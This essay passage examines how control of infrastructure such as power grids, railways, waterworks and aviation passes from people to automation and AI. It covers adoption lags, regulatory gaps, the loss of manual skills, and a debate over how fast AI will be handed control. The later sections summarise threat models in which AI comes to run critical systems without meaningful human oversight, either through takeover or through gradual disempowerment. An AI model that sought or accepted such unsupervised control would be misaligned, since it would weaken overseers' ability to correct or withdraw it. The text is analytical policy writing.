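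In an earlier version, Comin and Hobijn (2008), the average lag was 47 years and the median 35. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. The lag shortened by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented, and the trend was almost the same before and after 1950. Comin and Hobijn set aside about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise, including some that put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention.

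An adoption lag ends when a technology arrives in a country, so it is comparable to the time from invention to first regular service. By that measure, automatic telephone exchanges were fairly quick. Britain and Australia had them 23 years after Strowger's invention, and AT&T had them after 30. Their spread within each country was slow, taking another 59 to 79 years that the adoption lag doesn't include.

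Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries for the World Intellectual Property Organization. They found an average lag of 41 years. Their fitted trend implies that, worldwide, a technology invented 62 years after another has half the lag. In advanced economies, where nearly all of the handovers in the table took place, it takes 102 years for the lag to halve. For a technology invented in 1889, the advanced-economy trend gives a lag of about 25 years, close to the actual lag for telephone exchanges.

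The measured lag fell much more steeply after 1990, but that result is based on three generations of mobile network and, for advanced economies, on 12 observations. It is also biased toward short lags because the data end in 2023. A technology introduced in 2009, such as 4G, can't show a lag of more than 14 years, and countries it hasn't reached are missing. Energy and transport technologies had longer lags than digital ones, at 56 years for solar power and 37 for electric cars. They are the closest in the sample to critical infrastructure because they too need expensive equipment and networks.

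The same problem affects any claim that handovers are speeding up. The chemical column went from invention to service in about five years, and Google's cooling in about two, but a handover that began in 2016 can count as finished only if it took ten years or less. These two were also small projects, each with one owner.

A technology can arrive in a country long before people there use it heavily. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) estimates both when each of 25 technologies reached a country and how intensively people there used it. The distinction matters for equipment that is widely installed but seldom used, such as automatic landing. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that technologies don't follow an S-shaped curve once intensity of use is included, so a historian can't safely project the second half of a handover from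 the first.

### Which cases get recorded

Even in the large studies, a technology's start date can shift by decades depending on which event is counted. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a 1973 General Motors prototype, but electric cars were on sale around 1900, and counting from then would roughly triple the lag.

The handover cases include almost no poorer countries, where handovers could be slower or faster. Technologies have usually reached these countries later, and Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use them about half as intensively as advanced ones. But a country with few manual exchanges or old metro lines has less to convert. Many developing countries skipped much of the fixed telephone network and went directly to mobile.

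The cases are also the ones that left good records: a monopoly with its own archive, devices required by law, and systems that failed badly enough for investigators to publish a report. Thousands of small waterworks probably automated without dispute or publicity, so the row for American waterworks is blank. Including them would make handovers look quicker and calmer. However, companies also drop automation projects without telling anyone, whereas the FAA's failure is well known because Congress's auditors reported on it repeatedly.

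## Gaps in law and institutions

Regulators, investigators and courts all played a part in past handovers, but none was responsible for deciding whether a task should pass from people to machines. The cases also exposed three narrower gaps. Accident investigators could not enforce their advice, the law was vague about whose decision prevails, and who pays, when a person and a machine disagree, and people kept as backups lost their skills. Newer rules and guidance on AI address only some of these gaps.

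### Nobody decides on the whole

A regulator normally approves one piece of equipment, and each owner then decides whether to use it. Spain's voltage rules dealt with power plants one at a time, and in April 2025 the plants' combined responses pushed the rising voltage higher. The FAA also approved the 737 MAX without fully understanding MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software.

Governments have occasionally considered a handover as a whole, as President Reagan's task force did in 1981 for the flight engineer's job. Congress made the decision for entire industries when it mandated the aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS and automatic train braking, each after a disaster.

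In December 2020, after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can operate a safety-critical function without a command from the crew. It also gave the FAA more control over the company employees who approve designs on the agency's behalf. Crashes are too rare to show yet whether these changes have made new aircraft safer. Certification has slowed, and the last two versions of the MAX were still waiting for approval at the end of 2025, years later than Boeing had planned. An unrelated problem with the engines' anti-icing system caused part of that delay.

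A European railway regulation of 2013 comes closer to a general remedy. A company that plans a technical, operational or organisational change must judge whether it is significant for safety, using six criteria:

- the worst credible result of a failure;
- how new the change is;
- how complex it is;
- whether the company can monitor it afterwards and intervene;
- whether the company can go back to the old system;
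- how it adds to earlier changes that each seemed too small to count.

Under the EU's railway risk assessment regulation (402/2013), a company proposing a significant change must carry out a full risk assessment, which an independent body checks. The criteria for significance include whether the change can be reversed and how it adds to recent changes that weren't judged significant. These two criteria suit handovers to automated control well, because a railway can lose its fallback through a series of minor steps. However, the company proposing the change decides whether it is significant, and the regulation doesn't cover the combined effect of many companies' decisions.

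### Recommendations without force

The US National Transportation Safety Board first recommended automatic train control 38 years before Congress required it. The Department of Transportation must answer each of the board's recommendations within 90 days, but it can refuse to follow them. The board relied mainly on publicity, including its list of most wanted improvements, and automatic train control was on that list for 18 years before the law passed.

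Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1974. Keeping investigators and regulators apart makes sense because a board that also wrote the rules would have to judge its own decisions after a crash. It would also have to weigh costs, and train braking cost so much that a board with the power to require it might have hesitated too.

Reliability standards for the American power grid were voluntary at the time of the August 2003 blackout. The task force that investigated it made mandatory standards its first recommendation, and Congress provided for them in 2005. Since June 2007 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body under federal supervision, has enforced standards with fines that can exceed $1 million a day.

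The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) can enforce only what a standard covers. After a cold spell in 2011, its staff and federal officials recommended that power stations prepare better for winter, but the preparations remained voluntary. Mandatory winter standards followed another cold spell in February 2021, when more than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses lost power and more than 200 people died.

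### When a person and a machine disagree

After the Überlingen collision, ICAO settled whether pilots should follow TCAS or a controller when their instructions conflict, but not who pays if the aircraft collide. Courts in three countries held different parties responsible for it. In 2006 a German court found Germany liable to the Tupolev's airline, because it had never validly transferred control of that airspace to the Swiss company Skyguide. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide. Spanish courts later ordered the American makers of the TCAS equipment to compensate some of the victims' families. The courts decided different legal questions and their rulings don't contradict one another, but a company installing a system like TCAS could hardly have predicted who would pay.

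One proposed principle is that responsibility should follow "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu trace its philosophical basis to de Sio and van den Hoven, who drew on a theory that people are morally responsible for an action if it came from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. For automated systems, this means somebody has to understand what the machine is doing and be able to intervene effectively. By that test, Spain's grid operators had some control before the cascade but none during it. Liu and Xu acknowledge that the concept has no agreed definition and remains mainly academic.

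European lawmakers have been more willing to set rules on liability for defective products than on fault in using them. The European Commission proposed a directive on fault-based claims over AI in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. A revised product liability directive will cover software, including AI, in products sold from 9 December 2026. Injured people won't have to prove negligence, and a court can presume a defect that is likely but excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property, so a factory can't use it to recover losses from a day's stopped production after a blackout. In the United States, many utilities' approved terms of service exclude liability for outages unless the utility was grossly negligent.

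### Bainbridge's ironies

A person can have full legal authority to take over from an automated system and still be unable to do the job. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial process plants, explains why this is likely. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers who see operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators with the tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operator then has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

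Taking over from the machine requires physical skill, which deteriorates without use. Experienced operators make a few well-judged adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot and have to correct themselves, as the chlorine controller did when its response was too strong. An expert who has spent years monitoring may now perform like an inexperienced operator. The machine usually fails when something unusual is happening, so the person taking over needs more skill than normal.

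Operators who take over from an automated system need knowledge of the process, which they retain by using it and seeing the results. They also need a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to respond to an alarm within seconds has no time to do this.

Automated systems are hard to monitor. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail, as FirstEnergy's did in 2003. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. For example, if a reservoir has a growing leak, its controller can keep the level normal by opening the inlet valve further.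 The level starts to fall only once the valve is fully open.

Bainbridge pointed out that a person asked to check a computer's decisions can judge whether they look acceptable but can't verify them in real time, because the computer was installed to decide better and faster than a person. She also reported concern that plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

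She suggested several remedies. A plant that can stop cheaply should shut down automatically. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. People who have to take over should control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or else practise on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults nobody has foreseen, so training should also cover general problem-solving.

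Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice on the job. If an autopilot fails dangerously once in 100,000 flight hours, a pilot who flies 620 hours a year would encounter such a failure about once in 160 years.

Her argument matters only where people are still supposed to take over. After the Bell System removed its switchboards, it didn't need to keep operators practiced at connecting local calls. A waterworks that shuts down safely at night needs skilled staff within hours, but an airliner needs them immediately.

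### Tests of pilots' skills

The argument in Bainbridge's paper rested on earlier research. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested part of that argument on 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. The pilots flew a NASA simulator with different amounts of automation, and the researchers secretly disabled the warnings that would have identified faulty instruments. An experienced copilot carried out tasks on request but offered no advice.

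The pilots had retained their basic handling skills fairly well. When they flew the arrival by hand, they missed about 10% of their assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet, compared with 2% on autopilot. With so few pilots, the difference wasn't statistically significant. Partial automation caused more trouble in the climb after an abandoned landing. Pilots who steered by hand while using the automatic throttle and an on-screen guide missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds. When they flew without the guide and set the thrust themselves, they missed two.

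They did much worse at working out where they were and what was wrong:

| Task | Pilots who failed, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Set the final approach course without the navigation computer | 4 |
| Identify the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 |
| Stay above the minimum height for the approach | 3 |
| Fly the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 |
| Hold altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 |
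| Hold heading with a faulty heading indicator | 6 |
| Avoid a stall warning when every airspeed reading was wrong | 15 |

Only one pilot completed the navigation exercise without an error. Nearly all the pilots noticed when an instrument failed, but many didn't compare it with the other instruments. Half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times before resolving the airspeed problem.

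About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their mental skills by actively following what the automation does. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Mind wandering also may not have caused the errors, since less capable pilots may find it harder to concentrate.

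The experiment tested the pilots on one day, with no earlier test from before they began using automation and no comparison group that had flown without it, so the results don't show how much skill they had lost. The contrast between handling and thinking is still informative, and it agrees with a 1971 experiment in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept most of their hand-eye skills but lost much of their memory for procedures.

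In a larger experiment, pilots with less practice did handle the aircraft worse. For *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand, without automatic guidance. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school.

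The two experiments are compatible. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as missing an altitude by 300 feet, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far each pilot strayed on average, which can reveal a small decline long before it causes a large error. But Haslbeck and Hoermann did not randomly assign pilots to long-haul or short-haul work, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap in performance.

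*Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) also reported that 30 airline pilots performed five basic instrument manoeuvres below the standard for an airline pilot's licence. Together these studies are good evidence that many pilots are out of practice, but weaker evidence about accidents, since a pilot can fly an untidy approach and still land safely.

In 2009, faulty airspeed readings caused the autopilot of Air France flight 447 to disconnect over the Atlantic, and the crew stalled the aircraft, which crashed. The accident report, quoted in *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, listed the lack of training in manual handling at high altitude as a contributing cause, so the crew may never have learned how to fly the aircraft manually in those conditions.

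### What pilots have to practise

American airline pilots must now practise for some of these situations. The *Pilots* section of the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires them to train in an advanced simulator every 24 months. They must fly by hand in slow flight, with unreliable airspeed readings, and through an instrument departure and arrival. They must also recover from a full stall and other dangerous attitudes. Every 36 months, they must practise recovering from a bounced landing.

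The rule requires simulator training but sets no minimum amount of hand flying with passengers on board. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a non-binding advisory document, encourages airlines to let pilots fly entire departures and arrivals by hand when conditions allow. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. It also warns that pilots know many of the standard exercises in advance, so these may not reveal their real skill. EASA has issued similar non-binding recommendations in Europe.

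Airline policies and monitoring can also discourage pilots from voluntarily practising manual flying. AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency* cites a 2019 survey by the airlines' international association in which only 36% of responding pilots said their airline supported manual flying without restrictions. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reported that some pilots avoid manual flying because they fear triggering alerts in the systems that record their flying. Airlines use these systems to find unsafe flying, but the fear of alerts may reduce the practice that would prevent it.

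Aviation still has more formal rules on practicing manual control than most infrastructure. Rijkswaterstaat gives staff a role in repairing failures at the Maeslant barrier. The Great Lakes design standards require an unattended waterworks to remain operable by hand, but a plant can meet such a requirement even if nobody has operated it by hand for years.

### Rules for AI in infrastructure

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest binding law on the subject. It classes an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in the management of road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in the supply of electricity, water, gas or heating. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU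 Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Makers of such systems will have to assess risks, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee and stop them. Companies that operate the systems must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also keep logs and report serious incidents. Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

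The Act leaves some doubt about whether the term "safety component" covers AI controllers. Its definition includes components whose failure endangers people or property, which could describe a controller that balances a power grid. But its introductory text describes safety components in infrastructure as systems that protect it without being needed for it to run, such as those that monitor water pressure. On that reading, an alarm could face stricter rules than the controller it monitors. Courts give the definition more weight than the introductory text, but they haven't yet had to decide such a case.

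The Act also leaves most aviation and main-line rail to those industries' own safety laws. Makers of AI for the listed infrastructure can usually check their own compliance without outside approval. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so the 16-month postponement exempts more systems. The Act requires operating companies to have trained supervisors, but not to show that staff could run the plant without AI.

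In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, including SCADA. The guidance advises companies to understand the risks of AI, use it only where it has a clear benefit, test it, and keep people responsible for safety. It warns about the loss of manual skills and advises against letting large language models make safety decisions. The recommendations address Bainbridge's concerns more directly than the AI Act does, but they are voluntary, with no deadline or penalty.

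NERC's standards bind the owners, operators and users of the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. The people who run the grid in real time must be certified. Their companies must have a plan to restore a lost control centre's functions within two hours, and must test it every year. This is one of the strongest fallback rules for any infrastructure, but a company could pass the test by switching to a second centre that runs the same AI software. NERC's papers on AI in real-time operations are only advisory. Its standards don't cover local distribution, where Entergy Louisiana uses its automatic rerouting system.

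| Instrument | Whom it binds | Main omission |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Makers and users of listed AI safety components, from December 2027 | No test of running the plant without AI |
| Joint guidance of December 2025 | Nobody | No means of enforcement |
| NERC standards | Companies on the high-voltage grid | Local distribution, and backup centres that share the same AI |

All three leave each company to decide whether to hand control to software, and none requires an authority to consider what would happen if many companies did so with similar software at the same time.

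### The cost of waiting

One objection to heavy rules is that they can delay machines that would save lives. Spain's slow revision of its voltage rules offers some support for this, as do the roughly six deaths a year that automatic train braking could have prevented on American railroads.

A safety review can still save more lives than it costs. Suppose it delays a system by $D$ years, the system would save $L$ lives a year, and the review has a probability $p$ of catching a flaw that would kill $N$ people. The review saves lives on balance if

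$$pN > LD$$

Suppose a one-year review delays a system that would save six lives a year, but might catch a flaw as deadly as the one in the 737 MAX, which killed 346 people. The review saves more lives than the delay loses, on average, if the probability $p$ that it prevents such a disaster is above 6/346, or about 1.7%. Nobody knows $p$ in advance, but the comparison supports stricter review for a controller that could black out a country than for one that can only stop a single pump.

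Cost delayed the adoption of automatic train braking more than safety reviews did. In Spain, the problem was an outdated rule that officials were slow to replace. A deadline for reviewing old rules would have helped more there than lighter testing.

The burden on small organisations is harder to dismiss, and it was one of the objections to the EPA's abandoned cybersecurity inspections. A village water plant with one part-time operator can't produce the same safety analysis as a national grid company, but it could set a fixed limit on chemical dosing and have the operator run the plant by hand for a day each year.

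## Whether AI will be given control faster

How much time lawmakers have to close these gaps depends on how soon AI takes over decisions in infrastructure. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the economy over decades and to spread slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Their critics expect people to hand over control much sooner because doing so will be profitable. Both sides argue mostly about the economy as a whole, so their premises may not hold for power grids, railways and waterworks.

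### The case for slowness

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, and distinguish three processes that each move at their own speed. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Application turns the method into a useful product. Diffusion spreads the product through organisations, which may have to change their working practices first. A laboratory can invent a better method without speeding up the other two processes.

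Narayanan and Kapoor draw some of their evidence from about 50 kinds of tool that predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most use decades-old statistical techniques and a few hand-picked variables. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, because complex models are hard to test for every situation in which they will be used. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, for example, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This strongly predicted sepsis in old records, but a warning that depends on it comes too late to be useful, because the doctor has already started treatment.

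Safety also limits how fast a machine can learn from real use. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, and its mistakes harmed no one. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. But developers can't expand each round of testing much until they trust the cars, and the process took more than two decades. Regulation adds delay too, as it does when medical devices need approval in the United States.

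Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the economic historian Paul David for their account of diffusion. Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but the productivity gains from electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in the statistics. A steam engine typically drove a whole factory through overhead shafts and belts, and replacing it with one large electric motor brought little benefit. The big gains came after owners rearranged their factories around the flow of production and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

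### The case for speed

Duncan Sabien makes the opposite case in MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns to stop the development of AI that could escape human control, though Sabien's essay belongs to a series in which authors speak for themselves. He argues that a very capable AI wouldn't have to seize the power grid or the financial system, because people would already have given it control. His argument has four steps:

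- AI makes work cheaper and better, so people adopt it willingly. His first example is the cooling of Google's data centres.
- Companies that insist on understanding each decision lose to those that don't. In his example, two investment firms have equally good AI advisers. One studies every recommendation while the other follows them blindly, makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day and earns far more.
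- AI lowers the cost of replacing old software, so companies keep moving to the best system available. The most capable AI therefore ends up running much of the economy.
- Withdrawal soon costs too much. A hospital that saves 200 patients a week with AI, instead of 100 without it, can't remove it without letting people die.

As evidence for the last step, Sabien recalls that the US government considered cutting electricity nationwide for two minutes when Edison died in 1931. Critics objected that this would be expensive and dangerous, and President Hoover asked people to dim their lights instead.

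Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* without assuming a sudden jump in AI's abilities. They agree with Sabien about competition and add three other pressures. AI systems are easy to copy, while human experts take years to train. Employers must follow many rules for human workers that don't apply to AI. Once people expect a job to disappear, they stop investing in the skills it needs, which makes automation more necessary.

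The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid progress in AI, replied directly to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The reply objects that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest users will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without any formal decision by their hospitals. It argues that general AI spreads this easily because people can consult it much as a lawyer consults a paralegal.

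Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that making a product available is different from diffusion, which depends on how much people use it and for what. They cited an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The survey is weak evidence about infrastructure in either direction, because a doctor who consults a chatbot still makes the decision, and engineers can't connect a chatbot to a city's circuit breakers on their own initiative.

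### Do monopolies have to compete?

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Sabien that requiring a person to approve every action rarely works, because the person ends up approving actions without really checking them, or a less safe competitor wins. They expect people to keep control through audits, monitoring and fixed limits instead. This is supervisory control, so they too expect machines to take over many individual decisions. They disagree with Sabien about how fast this will happen and whether the supervisors will have any real power.

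Sabien's example of the two investment firms leaves out the cost of rare mistakes. Suppose a firm makes $N$ trades a day and gains $g$ on each. A fraction $p$ of them go badly wrong and do damage $L$, of which the firm pays a share $s$. Its average daily profit is

$$N(g - spL)$$

Suppose a trade earns a firm $10, but one trade in 100,000 is bad and does $2 million in damage unless the firm catches it. A careful firm that makes 50 trades a day and catches every bad one earns $500 a day. A hasty firm that makes 1,000 trades a day and catches no bad ones loses an average of $10,000 a day if it pays for all the damage. If it pays for only a tenth, it earns an average of $8,000 a day and can drive the careful firm out of business.

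Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about safety races in steamboats, mining and meatpacking, which ended when regulators made companies bear the costs. They also note that Waymo, the self-driving company with the strongest reputation for safety, has outlasted more aggressive rivals. But this comparison covers only a handful of companies, and one rival, Cruise, fell behind largely because it lost its licence, so the example is better evidence for regulation than for the market's ability to reward caution.

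Sabien's second step fits infrastructure networks poorly. A household can't switch to a different water main or set of power lines, so a cautious utility may have higher costs but won't lose customers to a bolder one. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that monopolies are one way real markets differ from their simplified picture. Competition is much stronger between power stations and between airlines. But airlines have competed for decades without removing the second pilot, because regulators require all of them to have two.

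A monopoly can still have reasons to hurry, such as a shortage of skilled staff. It may also pay little of the cost of a failure, because many American utilities have limited liability for outages. In the formula, $s$ is then small, and a hasty decision can benefit the monopoly even without a competitor. A lack of competition therefore doesn't guarantee caution, though a monopoly can also move slowly, as AT&T did in its 59-year conversion.

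Countries might compete even where utilities don't. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such competition would lead governments to accept unsafe AI in civilian uses, because the accidents would mostly harm their own citizens. They compare nuclear weapons, which produced an arms race, with nuclear power, which produced a public backlash. The comparison fits infrastructure well, though accidents can also harm neighboring countries, as when Spain's blackout cut off Portugal.

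### Software that fits the old controls

Part of the historical delay came from adapting equipment and people's habits to a new machine. General software might avoid this by doing the job the way a person did. If AT&T had owned a machine in 1919 that could understand a caller saying "Main 2735", make the connection and write the billing ticket, it wouldn't have needed lettered dials, new directories or lessons in dialling.

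In the worked example of Feigenbaum and Gross's model, automating only the switch raised the unit cost from 85 to 90 because the firm lost its matching bonus. If a machine worked with the manual tasks as smoothly as an operator does, the firm would keep the bonus, and the unit cost would fall to 75 with one investment instead of eleven.

This advantage depends on equipment that software can operate. Spain's shunt reactors already responded to remote commands in 2025, so a program could have connected them without new machinery on site. But a handwheel needs a motor before software can turn it, and BNSF had to put up thousands of radio towers for automatic braking, regardless of how good its software was. The AI Futures Project concedes that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where they require robots or rebuilt factories. It expects AI to help overcome these barriers by assisting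 with the engineering and the bureaucracy.

AI could speed up some of the engineering. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that products relying on general AI still needed a lot of hand-written code. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), first published on the blog oliviahelens, replies that this claim is already out of date, since the programming tool Claude Code has written about 90% of its own code. Faster programming might have shortened the railroads' development of automatic braking, but it would have done less to shorten the testing of trains on real track.

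Organisations also depend on unwritten knowledge, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to slow AI's progress. An AI system that had read every document about the Maeslant barrier would still have to ask the engineers why some of the closing steps come in the order they do, and it would have to ask before those who knew had left.

General software is also harder to prove safe. Engineers can put fixed limits on a program that controls one valve, but a program that can issue all of an operator's commands needs limits on every command and on dangerous combinations of them. General software may therefore save years of installation but lose some of that time to extra testing. An operating company could avoid much of the extra testing by giving the software only a few commands, but this would make it less flexible.

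### Learning where mistakes are expensive

The prediction tools that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are used to make decisions about people, who may demand an explanation or go to court. These tools are therefore only indirect evidence about AI control of pumps and generators. Self-driving cars are a closer comparison because a control error can kill someone immediately.

The AI Futures Project replies that two decades can't be a natural minimum, because teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It argues that current AI needs so much practice because it learns inefficiently from data, and that this will improve. That is a fair criticism of using the history of self-driving cars as a forecast, but a machine that learned quickly would still need hundreds of faultless attempts to demonstrate a low failure rate, as the Maeslant barrier does. People get a driving licence on far less evidence,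 but a fault in shared software, unlike one person's bad habit, can affect every car that uses it.

Simulators can speed up both learning and testing, and the learned controller at the Japanese chemical works practised on one. But a simulator helps only as far as it resembles the real system, as the Swedish grid collapse of 1983 showed. Learning and testing should therefore cause the shortest delays for small, well-understood equipment that can be shut down safely, and the longest for whole networks, which rarely fail and whose failures are hard to simulate.

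Regulation supports the case for a slow handover less consistently. It has kept two pilots in the cockpit, but it has also forced airlines and railroads to automate faster. Kulveit and colleagues' point about uneven rules applies to American grid control rooms, where the rules for human operators are binding but the guidance on AI is not. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view a prescription as well as a prediction, so they don't assume the right rules will appear by themselves.

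The speed limits that Kapoor and Narayanan describe also apply only to organisations that adopt AI in the normal way. They point out in their reply to Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that an attacker doesn't have to wait for a company to change its procedures. They list power grids among the poorly defended systems, and a slow handover wouldn't protect a grid from somebody who uses AI to break into it.

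### Whether the past is a guide

Some critics doubt that older technologies are a good guide to AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks while people moved into more complex ones, but that AI may eventually do nearly all mental work better than people. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that institutions adopt technology slowly, but argues that this slowness is a fact about institutions and doesn't make AI a normal technology. Institutions still matter a great deal for infrastructure, however, because utilities and regulators decide which machines may act.

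The AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years of 2025, and to become capable enough to help remove other obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main obstacles lie outside the technology, so a better design can't remove them. They admit in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does begin to improve itself.

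The historical cases can't settle whether AI will be given control faster, because none of the machines in them could negotiate with a regulator or redesign itself. They do suggest which delays greater intelligence would shorten. It would have helped with AT&T's early switches and the FAA's failed software, but much less with the railroads' objection to the cost of automatic braking, unless it had also made the equipment far cheaper.

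### Taking control back

Sabien is right that automated control can be very expensive to withdraw once people depend on it. After the Bell System had removed its switchboards and operators, it couldn't have returned to manual service without rebuilding much of the network.

But people have taken control back from machines several times. American railroads let their early automatic train stops fall out of use, and the Dutch water authority gave staff a larger role at the Maeslant barrier. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX around the world within days of its second crash, at great cost to Boeing and the airlines. These withdrawals were possible because a fallback existed. Trains could run without the stops, and most of the world's airliners were of other types. If a single AI model ran many countries' grids, all their operators would need a working fallback on the same day to withdraw it. No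 past withdrawal has required fallbacks on nearly that scale.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right that expecting AI reduces investment in skills, the fallback of skilled workers could weaken before automation arrives. AT&T's history is some evidence against this, since the company kept hiring operators for exchanges it was about to convert. The Japanese chemical company did lack replacements for its ageing staff, but its account gives no sign that young people had avoided the work because they expected AI to do it. The argument is more worrying for jobs that take years to learn, because training can't fix a shortage in them quickly.

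Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that strengthens the trend towards AI. He argues that people will interpret what is happening, organise and resist, so the process could stall, reverse or split between countries. History partly supports him. Pilots' unions have opposed cockpits with one pilot, and American states stopped federal cybersecurity inspections of waterworks. But AT&T automated despite hostile hearings in Congress, so opposition doesn't reliably stop a handover that the infrastructure's owner wants.

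### Google's code and American firms

Current figures can support either side. The Decoder reported in April 2026 that AI was producing 75% of Google's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, though Google is a single technology company and coding suits AI very well. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that 22% of American firms, across all kinds of business, were using AI in July.

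Neither measures control of infrastructure. When AI writes code and an engineer decides whether to accept it, AI has an advisory role, even if it wrote every line. The code may also have nothing to do with physical equipment. Machines can also take over vital decisions without AI, as the Maeslant barrier's computer did in 1998.

The figure for firms counts a bakery that uses AI to write advertisements the same way as a power company. It also doesn't separate utilities that use a chatbot to answer customers from those that let AI operate circuit breakers. Many waterworks belong to towns, so a survey of businesses may miss them.

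Counting users also doesn't show how much they use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. Hours are a better measure of how much office work has changed, but they would be misleading for infrastructure, where a program that acts for one second a year could black out a city.

A useful measure would cover one decision, such as when to connect a shunt reactor. It would give the share of the network where AI makes that decision without waiting for approval, and the share where staff have recently shown that they can make it themselves. Nobody appears to publish such figures for any country's infrastructure.
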